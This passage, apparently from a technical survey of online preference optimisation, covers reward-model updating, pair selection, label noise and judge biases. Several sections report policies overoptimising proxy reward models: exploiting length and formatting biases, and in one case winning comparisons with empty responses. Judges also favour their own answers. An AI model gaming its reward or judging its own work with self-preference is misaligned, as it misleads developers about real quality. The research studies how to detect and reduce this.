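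In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with seven billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers used these labels to train a smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Because the larger model could score any response, they could see when the smaller model's scores stopped reflecting real improvement in the policy.

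Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round as the small reward model came closer to the large one, but some remained after four rounds under every design. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round.

Wolf and colleagues tried training each new reward model on the latest labels only, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on every label collected so far. Keeping every label worked far better than the other two. It also requires more training, since the fourth reward model trains on 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000. D2PO keeps updating the same discriminator with each new batch of gold labels. Wolf and colleagues' result suggests that D2PO might benefit from training on older gold labels as well, but they tested a different algorithm and retrained each reward model from the same starting point.

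Results also depended on which model each round of policy training started from. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. Updating the reward model can therefore come too late if the policy has already learned to exploit the old one. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was more robust but limited how far the policy could improve.

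### Correcting a reward model with scarce expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, apply the same idea to tasks that only experts can judge well. A cheap proxy reward model scores most of the policy's responses, and an expert occasionally corrects the proxy with a detailed critique and a score out of 100. The policy trains with reinforcement learning closely related to GRPO, again not DPO. A stronger language model takes the place of the human expert.

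Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both cases the proxy started as a copy of the policy's model with a grading prompt. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, using roughly 100,000 expert judgments. Ye and Benton measure the other methods by how much of this gain they recover.

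| Proxy reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its grading rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Updated by fine-tuning on expert critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For stories, 80% of the gain is about 31 points and 8% is about 3, so fine-tuning the proxy on new critiques made a very large difference. Rewriting the rubric helped with stories, but only the first time, and on research plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. The first batch for fine-tuning had to be large, typically several thousand expert judgments, because smaller batches initially made the proxy agree less with the expert. The reward model in D2PO, by contrast, seemed to adapt to five examples.

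The kind of feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict the expert's score without learning from the critiques. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the policy always overoptimised against it within 200 steps. Proxies that learned from the critiques lasted much longer before this happened. Updating a reward model may therefore require more than new scores, although this finding comes from one task.

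### How accurate must an out-of-date reward model be?

Ye and Benton derive a simple condition for when training against a proxy should still help. Let $R^*(x,y)$ be the expert's score and $A(x,y)$ the proxy's advantage, its score for a response minus its average for that prompt. A small training step changes the policy's probabilities by $\Delta\pi$, so the expected expert score changes by

$$\Delta J=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R^*(x,y)\right].$$

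If the step raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, then $\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx\epsilon\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)$ for some small $\epsilon$, and

$$\Delta J\approx\epsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[R^*(x,y)\,A(x,y)\big].$$

The expert's score should rise whenever the proxy's advantages correlate positively with it on the policy's current responses, so the proxy can be inaccurate in many ways and still be useful. Agreement on old responses doesn't affect this correlation, which is an average over current responses only.

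In practice the condition was too optimistic, overwhelmingly predicting improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that failures such as incoherent or very long responses can appear suddenly, so a calculation based on small steps misses them. A positive correlation is encouraging, but developers still need some fresh expert judgments to know when to stop training.

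A final experiment tests updating more directly. Ye and Benton took the proxies from three successive stages of story training and used each one, without further updates, to train a new policy from scratch. All three agreed with the expert about equally on the starting model's responses, but after several hundred steps the later proxies agreed with the expert more than the first. The second and third proxies recovered the whole gain, while the first, trained only on the starting model's responses, did not. The later proxies had also learned from more critiques in total, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of fresh data from that of extra data. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

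## Which responses should be paired and sent for labelling?

OAIF samples two responses to each prompt, so it needs no rule for pairing them. Several other methods sample four or more and pair the best with the worst. The policy learns only from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so the pairing rule affects what it learns even if every label is right.

### Five rules applied to one prompt

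Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" and the policy writes four responses, in the order A to D. The labeller scores them out of 10. The implicit reward shows which ones the policy itself favours.

| Response | Labeller's score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: times for soft, medium and hard eggs, and when to start the timer | 8 | 0.1 |
| B: the same times, but not when to start the timer | 7 | 0.5 |
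| C: the time for a hard egg only | 5 | 0.4 |
| D: a history of egg dishes, with no times | 2 | −0.6 |

Each of the five rules below picks a different pair. The last column gives the weight of the DPO update, which is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the reverse of the labelled order.

| Rule | Chosen, rejected | What the pair teaches | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random samples (here, the first two) | A, B | Say when to start the timer | 0.60 |
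| Best against worst | A, D | Answer the question | 0.33 |
| First pair at least three points apart | A, C | Cover softer eggs and the timer | 0.57 |
| Smallest difference in implicit reward | B, C | Cover softer eggs | 0.48 |
| Largest difference in implicit reward | B, D | Answer the question | 0.25 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the safest label, because a labeller is unlikely to reverse a gap of six points. But the policy already prefers A to D, so it learns less from the pair. The random pair teaches a finer distinction and gets the largest weight, because the policy wrongly prefers B. However, a one-point gap may be a labelling error, in which case the large update would go in the wrong direction. A minimum gap, like the two points that Tsai and colleagues required, removes such pairs but also discards some real distinctions.

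Best against worst also needs more labelling than the two rules based on implicit reward, because it requires a score for all four responses. The implicit-reward rules choose a pair using only probabilities from the policy and the reference model, so only that pair needs a label. This makes them the natural choice when labels are expensive.

A small difference in implicit reward (a small implicit margin) means that the policy's preference between two responses is weak, even though the responses may differ in quality. For example, B and C have nearly the same implicit reward, but the labeller scores them two points apart.

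### How the sampler affects the speed of learning

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how fast DPO approaches the best policy under different ways of sampling pairs. They define the policy's error on a pair as

$$\delta(y,y') = \big[r(y)-r(y')\big]-\beta\big[\rho_\theta(y)-\rho_\theta(y')\big],$$

the true difference in reward minus the difference in implicit reward. The best policy has zero error on every pair.

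Their main theorems assume a finite set of responses, each with its own adjustable parameter, so what is learned about one response does not carry over to similar ones. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and every update uses the exact gradient with a prescribed learning rate. The table shows the largest possible error after $T$ updates.

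| Sampler | Bound on the error | After five updates |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses uniformly at random | $0.588^T$ | 0.07 |
| Mixture guided by the true reward | $0.5^{\,2^T-1}$ | $5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Mixture guided by the implicit reward | $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

Under uniform sampling, the error shrinks by a constant factor with each update (linear convergence). Under the mixtures, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each update (quadratic convergence). A three-response example proves that uniform sampling cannot, in general, converge faster than linearly.

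The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Near the best policy, the correction from a pair is about $\sigma'(z)\,\delta$, where $z$ is the pair's true difference in reward and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. The slope is smaller when $z$ is large, so uniform sampling corrects widely separated pairs too slowly. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(z)$ evens out the corrections, and the right learning rate then cancels the error to first order. This weight splits neatly into two parts:

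$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + \big(e^{z}+e^{-z}\big).$$

The 2 corresponds to uniform pairs. The bracket corresponds to pairs with one response sampled in proportion to $e^{r}$, which tends to be good, and the other in proportion to $e^{-r}$, which tends to be bad. Nobody knows the true reward in practice, so the third sampler in the table uses the implicit reward instead.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the weight is 4 for two equally good responses and 5.09 for two with the widest possible gap. In theory, then, sampling should favour contrasting pairs only slightly. Shi and colleagues interpret pairing the best response with the worst as an approximation to the contrasting part of the mixture, leaving out the uniform part.

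A language model can't usefully sample uniformly from all possible text, most of which is gibberish. The practical sampler replaces the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. Some pairs then consist of two ordinary samples. For the others, the sampler mixes the scores $h$ that the policy and the reference model give to each possible next token:

$$h_1=\tfrac32h_\theta-\tfrac12h_{\text{ref}},\qquad h_2=\tfrac12h_\theta+\tfrac12h_{\text{ref}}.$$

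The first response comes from a version of the model that exaggerates what training has changed, using the same formula as SPA's imaginary, more strongly trained model. The second comes from a version halfway between the trained model and the reference model.

After three rounds on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, the resulting policy beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts. Ordinary online DPO, which uses on-policy pairs, reached 78.3%, and training on pairs from the reference model reached 73.3%. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. The paper's headline gain of 7.4 points is over pairs from the reference model. The gain over ordinary online DPO was 2.4 points on the first set and 0.9 on the second, which was less than the variation between repeated runs on that set. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results,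 with no check on public benchmarks.

### Searching beyond what the policy usually writes

If a good response is very improbable under both the policy and the reference model, these samplers will rarely produce it, so the labeller will rarely get to reward it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make online DPO extremely slow. In their example, which has only two possible responses, online DPO has a constant probability of staying well short of the best policy for up to $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. With $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The proof requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.087, so it doesn't cover the common setting of 0.1.

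Their method, XPO, samples one response from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the reference model. It then adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

Minimising this term makes typical reference-model responses less probable and leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. With the bonus, the number of pairs needed depends on how well a single distribution could cover the responses of every policy that training might produce, and no longer grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. This guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a loss that is hard to minimise.

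Xie and colleagues tested XPO on the Llama-3 starting model and prompts that Dong and colleagues had used. They also evaluated Dong and colleagues' final model, which had trained on the best and worst of eight responses.

| Training over three rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, two responses | 27.33% | 24.9 | 72.93% |
| XPO, two responses | 29.35% | 27.2 | 75.97% |
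| Iterative DPO, best and worst of eight | 31.7% | 23.1 | 78.62% |

XPO scored higher than iterative DPO with the same number of responses. But Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by three or four points on the two chat benchmarks, which is more than XPO's lead on either. The chat results also don't show whether using two responses is better than using the best and worst of eight, since each did better on one benchmark.

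### Including the sampling step in the gradient

Guo and colleagues' stop-gradient leaves out the effect of an update on the next pairs. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) includes that effect. It starts from a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The outer problem is to find the reward function that best predicts the labels. The inner problem is to find the best policy for that reward, and this policy generates the pairs used in the outer problem.

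Solving the two together would normally require second derivatives, which are impractical for a large model. SAIL avoids this by writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, which leaves a single objective. If $F=\log\sigma(\beta[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)])$, the gradient to follow is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta F]+\mathbb{E}\big[F\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big].$$

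The first term is the ordinary online DPO update. The second makes the policy more likely to write pairs with a high $F$. Ding and colleagues call this exploration, because $F$ is highest when the two responses differ greatly. But $F$ is high only when the policy already predicts the label with confidence. In the egg example, the term would favour the pair B and D over B and C, even though the policy has more to learn from B and C.

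With Llama-3-8B, the trained policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 39.1% after offline DPO. It was 50.4% when SAIL mixed in fresh pairs labelled by the implicit reward, and 47.2% when a reward model labelled them. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra term from that of fresh responses. In tests on a smaller model, these two versions of SAIL took 86% and 189% longer than offline DPO, respectively. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) adapts SAIL's objective for unreliable labellers by minimising the worst loss that any labeller close to the assumed one could cause.

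### The case for choosing informative pairs

Active selection chooses pairs for labelling by how much the policy is expected to learn from them. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a Llama-3-8B policy that had been through one round of offline DPO. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs. The researchers selected one of these pairs by its implicit margin and had PairRM, a small reward model, label it.

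Pairs with the smallest margin worked better than random pairs, and random pairs worked better than those with the largest margin. The order was the same when each prompt supplied one random pair and the selection was among prompts. The policy's own ranking agreed with the label on 54–55% of the small-margin pairs and 61–63% of the large-margin ones, so labels on small-margin pairs gave the policy more new information.

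Adding labels could even lower performance. When selection across prompts favoured small margins, performance fell as the training set grew from 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, because the last 5,000 pairs had the largest margins. Over three rounds, small-margin selection kept improving the policy, while random selection improved it at first and then made it worse.

Yang and colleagues also recommend labelling more pairs in early rounds, since a better early policy produces better data for later ones. The evidence for this is slight. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 13.49% with a shrinking budget, 13.11% with a constant one and 12.05% with a growing one, while the constant budget did slightly better with PairRM as judge. PairRM was also the main judge in the selection experiments, with GPT-4 as a second judge. PairRM's labels were treated as correct, so the experiments don't show what happens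 if a labeller makes more mistakes on the pairs that are hardest for the policy.

*OPTune* (2024) tries to reduce the compute needed to generate responses by writing new ones each round only for the prompts whose current responses have the lowest rewards. It keeps the old responses for the rest. In one round of ordinary online training, the lower-scoring half of the prompts accounted for 68.6% of the total gain in reward. Part of that may be chance, because a prompt can land in the lower half through an unlucky sample, and a new sample would then score higher even if the policy hadn't improved.

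OPTune also gives pairs with a larger reward gap more weight in the DPO loss. This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because OPTune's gap comes from the labeller, while their margin comes from the policy. A pair can be easy for the labeller and hard for the policy. In the egg example, the labeller scores A and C three points apart, but the policy ranks the wrong response higher.

### Does selection beat random pairs?

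*Random Is Hard to Beat* used the random-pair results reported earlier as the baseline for a test of active selection. Oh and colleagues gave both methods the same number of labels and 625 training steps. Their selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are most uncertain, measured by entropy, and then takes the pairs with the largest implicit margin from those prompts.

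The table shows some of the results, averaged over repeated runs. As before, the labeller also judges the win rate. The accuracy change is in percentage points.

| Labeller, policy and task | Win rate, random / selected | Accuracy change, random / selected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | 85.1% / 66.4% | +0.48 / +0.71 |
| GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 54.7% / 49.0% | +0.09 / +0.05 |
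| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | 60.9% / 61.5% | +1.18 / +0.29 |
| Beaver-7B, Gemma-2B, harmlessness | 54.9% / 75.9% | −9.55 / +0.06 |
| DeBERTa, Gemma-2B, harmlessness | 78.9% / 97.4% | −12.35 / −0.39 |
| DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 80.7% / 43.9% | +1.11 / −9.42 |

Selecting pairs brought no consistent gain. With labellers from the GPT-5 family, it gave a lower win rate than random pairs in all six comparisons, and on UltraFeedback, policies trained with it performed about as well as the starting model. Selection also lengthened each cycle of writing candidates, choosing pairs and updating the policy from 9 seconds to 181. The extra computation matters less if people supply the labels, because their time may cost far more.

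The exception was Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With random pairs and either the DeBERTa or the Beaver-7B reward model as labeller, some runs collapsed and average accuracy dropped sharply, whereas with selected pairs it barely changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile training. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern on harmlessness with DeBERTa, but the last row of the table shows the reverse on UltraFeedback, where selection caused the loss. With so few runs per setting, a single collapse can determine the average, so selection isn't a dependable safeguard against collapse.

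They also find that a policy can win more comparisons while losing general ability. They report that policies trained on DeBERTa's labels often won over 90% of comparisons while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. No average in their tables shows both a win rate that high and a drop that large. The closest is Qwen3-1.7B with random pairs, which won 97.9% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 5.33 points of accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reported average and spread imply that one of the three runs won only about 29%, so a collapse may sometimes lower the win rate too. In a Gemma-2B run labelled by Beaver-7B, the policy gave an empty response to all 16 sampled prompts by step 500, yet its win rate was above 70%.

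These experiments are weaker evidence against active selection in general. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which picks the pairs with the largest implicit margins, and Yang and colleagues had already found that this works worse than random selection. The two papers' results on large margins are therefore largely consistent, but neither paper shows whether small-margin pairs would beat random ones with a labeller as capable as GPT-5. The nearest evidence is from D2PO, where selecting uncertain pairs generally did no better than choosing at random. Oh and colleagues also tested only policies with at most seven billion parameters, and they suspect that selection would help even less with larger models, which have more knowledge from pretraining.

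## What happens when the labels are wrong?

Every automatic labeller makes mistakes, and the harm depends on how they are distributed. Random errors reverse labels regardless of what the responses contain, so they partly cancel out over many pairs. Systematic errors repeatedly favour a feature such as length or bold text, and a policy can learn that feature as easily as it learns quality.

### Random errors weaken the signal

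Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model random error as a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, that a label is the wrong way round. Take a pair in which one response is truly better, and let $m$ be its implicit reward minus that of the other response. A correct label gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(m)$ and a flipped one gives $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so the expected DPO loss is

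$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-(1-\varepsilon)$. With clean labels, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the derivative is always negative, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. With any flips at all, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$, which gives a best margin of

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

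This is about 1.39 when a fifth of the labels are wrong and 0.41 when two-fifths are. It falls to zero when half are wrong, and the model learns nothing from the labels.

Random flips therefore shrink the learned preference without reversing it. Even the smaller margin can be large enough. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1.39 makes the odds in favour of the better response about a million times what they were under the reference model. However, the formula describes an average over many labels, and in practice each pair usually gets only one, so the errors have to cancel out across similar pairs. Wrong labels are probably more harmful when a policy trains repeatedly on the same data, because it can learn the individual mistakes.

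A flipped label also has more influence than a correct one on any pair that the policy already ranks correctly. In the first section's example, where the margin was 0.3, the correct label had a weight of 0.426 and the flipped one 0.574. The ratio between the two weights is $e^m$, so at a margin of 3 a wrong label has about twenty times the weight of a correct one. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, the margin stops growing at 1.39, because at that point each wrong label has four times the weight of a correct one, which cancels out the correct labels being four times as common.

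*ROPO* (2024) identifies this weighting as a way that DPO can amplify errors. It also proves that the DPO loss can separate correct labels from flipped ones only when the policy is close enough to the best policy. The policy must be even closer if the responses are similar in quality or flips are frequent. A high loss early in training is therefore poor evidence that a label is wrong.

### Losses that allow for random errors

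Conservative DPO (cDPO) gives the recorded label a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite label a weight of $\varepsilon$. SPA uses this kind of soft label for its doubtful pairs. If the recorded labels are already noisy, cDPO in effect applies the noise a second time, and the margin that minimises the loss at $\varepsilon=0.2$ falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

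$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The table compares the three losses at a margin of 0.3 when a fifth of the labels are wrong. The average push is the weight on correct labels times their share of all labels, minus the weight on flipped labels times their share.

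| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push in the right direction | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.226 | 1.39 |
| cDPO | 0.226 | 0.374 | 0.106 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.426 | No limit |

rDPO's average push is the same as DPO's on clean labels, but each flipped label does more damage than under DPO, so rDPO depends on having enough correct labels to outweigh them. Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. Developers also have to know the flip rate or find a good value by trial.

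In one experiment, the team trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO reached 0.83. The task was easy, and the flips followed exactly the pattern that rDPO assumes.

rDPO did less well in a later comparison by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on safety preferences and flipped up to 30% of the labels. Their comparison included Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which adds a parameter that controls how much each pair counts in training. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a safety classifier called MD-Judge identified the unsafe responses.

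| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flipped | Unsafe responses, no flips | Unsafe responses, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO and Dr. DPO were already far ahead of DPO before any labels were flipped, so most of their lead at 30% flipped can't come from handling the artificial errors better. They may handle errors already in the dataset better, or they may simply train this model more effectively. However, with 30% of labels flipped, both methods kept about three-quarters of their improvement over the untrained model's 40.2% win rate, while DPO kept about two-fifths.

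CompassDPO uses the policy's margins to find suspect labels. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses a few of the labels that the policy most strongly contradicts, and throughout training it limits the influence of unusually high losses. All of these comparisons used fixed datasets. In online training, a label that contradicts the policy may correct one of the policy's errors, so a method that discounts such labels could leave those errors in place.

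### Why systematic errors are worse online

Suppose the labeller's score for a response is its true reward $r(x,y)$ plus a bonus $b(x,y)$ for something irrelevant. The best policy for that labeller is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{b(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Collecting more labels brings the policy closer to the biased target without removing the last factor. If the labeller prefers a bulleted answer to an equally good plain one 62% of the time, the difference in bonus is 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy raises the odds of the bulleted answer by a factor of about 150. This labeller could still score well on a test set, because a small bonus changes the verdict only when two responses are close in quality.

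The same bias affects offline training, but a fixed dataset contains a fixed number of biased examples. In online training, the policy moves towards whatever the labeller overrates and then produces more of it. For example, a labeller might always prefer a confident false answer to a careful true one but make no other mistakes. If a share $f$ of the policy's responses are false, the labeller gets a pair wrong whenever it contains one false response and one true one, so it mislabels a share $2f(1-f)$ of pairs.

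At first, when 5% of responses are false, 9.5% of the labels are wrong. When training has raised the share of false responses to 30%, 42% of the labels are wrong, although the labeller hasn't changed. At 95%, the error rate is back to 9.5%, because both responses in most pairs are false. Label accuracy is then the same as at the start, but the policy nearly always gives false answers and rarely writes a true one for comparison.

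Pairing the best response with the worst can speed this up. If 5% of responses are false and the policy generates eight for each prompt, there is a 34% chance that at least one is false, and this labeller would pick a false one as the best.

A similar process probably contributed to the decline of the fixed reward models in D2PO's experiments, described earlier. The noise-robust losses offer little protection because they are designed for random errors. With a flip rate of 20%, rDPO would treat the 62% preference for bullets as a true preference of 70% reduced by random flips, and would strengthen the bias. cDPO would reduce the preference to 57% but would also weaken the policy's preference for better answers.

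### Length

Length is the bias with the most evidence from trained policies. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the preferred responses averaged 325 words and the others 239. In conversations judged by people, the averages were 192 and 160 words. This suggests that GPT-4 favours length more than people do, but the prompts and models differed, so the comparison is not conclusive.

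Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher out of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. Longer answers may be more complete, so this association may not be entirely bias.

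When labellers favour longer responses, policies can learn to write them, as those trained with OSP did. The most direct remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the labeller's score, which raised length-adjusted win rates in both DICE and Dong and colleagues' experiments. But the penalty applies to useful detail as well as padding, so choosing its strength partly means deciding how long answers should be.

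A length-adjusted win rate deals only with the evaluation. The policy has already learned whatever the labels rewarded.

### Position

A judge that favours the first response it reads has a systematic bias, but in ordinary online DPO its errors are random, because both responses are sampled from the same policy and the better one is equally likely to be in either position. If a judge picks the first response regardless of quality on 40% of pairs and judges the rest correctly, 20% of its labels will be wrong, and the best margin is 1.39, as before.

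Position bias is more harmful when the two responses come from different sources. If a developer always shows the policy's response first and a stronger model's second, a bias towards the first position becomes a bias towards the policy's response. Shuffling the order turns this back into random error. Querying the judge in both orders and averaging, as OAIF does, removes a constant bonus for position but requires a second query.

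None of the training experiments in the earlier sections isolates how much position bias harms a policy. The closest evidence comes from Meta-Rewarding, where the meta-judge developed such a bias during training.

### Formatting and tone

Zhang and colleagues measured the preference for style alone by taking responses with a feature such as bold text and removing only that feature. They made 200 pairs of original and edited responses for each feature. The table shows how often each labeller preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. An unbiased labeller would score about 50%.

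| Labeller | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, a judge trained for the task | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr's implicit reward | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

The biases vary widely between labellers, and reducing one can increase another. For example, the training that produced OffsetBias didn't target formatting, but it weakened the preference for bold text and strengthened the preference for lists.

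Very little biased data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs that favoured lists, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Adding the same amount of data favouring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

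In a further experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and four reward models labelled them for DPO. All four trained policies used more bold text and lists than the original model, including the one trained on labels from a reward model whose own training data contained neither. Each policy was trained for a single round on the original model's responses. The paper reports that policies exploit these biases especially easily in online training, because adding formatting is easier than improving an answer.

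The experiment shows that filtering the labeller's training data isn't enough to fix the problem, and filtering also discards a large share of the data. More specific instructions may help, since the formatting bias was weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had to rate helpfulness, honesty and two other qualities separately. However, ArmoRM, a reward model that also scores several qualities, still preferred bold text 98% of the time, though it was close to neutral on lists and emojis.

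### Training a judge to ignore irrelevant features

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses several biases at once by training the judge in three stages. In the first, the judge learns to apply written criteria. In the second, the researchers change features that shouldn't affect the verdict, including the order, length and formatting of the answers. They then use DPO to train the judge to prefer judgments that follow the criteria over judgments swayed by these changes. In the third, reinforcement learning rewards the judge for reaching the same conclusion whether it scores two answers separately or compares them directly.

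The eight-billion-parameter version of the judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of a public test set, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from. Leaving out the stage aimed at reducing bias lowered agreement by only about one percentage point, to 75.7%. Agreement may understate that stage's value, because a judge can become less biased without changing many verdicts on an ordinary test set.

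FairJudge's separate scores and direct comparisons were consistent in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the starting model. In the remaining cases, about a third, the label could depend on whether the developer asks for separate scores or a direct comparison. The experiments measure the judge's accuracy, consistency and speed, but don't test a policy trained on its labels.

### Do judges favour their own text?

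Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. It matters more in methods such as DNO, where the judge rates the policy's responses alongside its own, than in methods such as self-rewarding, where the policy writes both responses. Even when the policy writes both, a judge may favour the one that more closely resembles its own writing.

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether models favour their own answers when they don't know who wrote what. In Ansari and colleagues' study, eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes well. On average, the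 models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight did so, by 0.32 to 2.94 places, and removing the scoring criteria made little difference. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference without using generated text. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, an average advantage of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. In a second analysis, which kept all ten judges but allowed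 the size of the effect to differ between them, there was no significant self-preference on average. But the effect varied substantially between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that each judge was neutral.

The two results may be compatible, because judges may favour their own writing style. Medical answers carry traces of a model's style, while prewritten sentences do not. The task also differed, since Chae and colleagues' judges scored one set at a time and Ansari and colleagues' judges ranked eight answers side by side.

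The medical study also doesn't fully separate bias from a genuine difference in standards. A model that favours caution will write cautious answers and rank any cautious answer highly, whoever wrote it. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet known whether the models' own rankings or the outside ones are closer to expert opinion.

Naming the source also had different effects across studies. Chae and colleagues told judges that a set was either "your own selection" or another language model's, and the first description raised scores by 0.43 points whether or not it was true. When Ansari and colleagues showed the actual model names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Online labelling doesn't require the source, so developers can leave it out, but the medical results suggest that this won't remove the bias.

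Both studies test how models evaluate finished work. Neither trains a policy on the verdicts, so how much self-preference affects online DPO remains unknown.

### When several judges help

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families, though they didn't test such a panel as a labeller. A panel should reduce self-preference. By their figures, if all eight judges' ranks were averaged, a model's preference for its own answer would move that answer by about 0.15 places instead of 1.22. The benefit would be smaller if other judges shared that preference, as models from the same family might.

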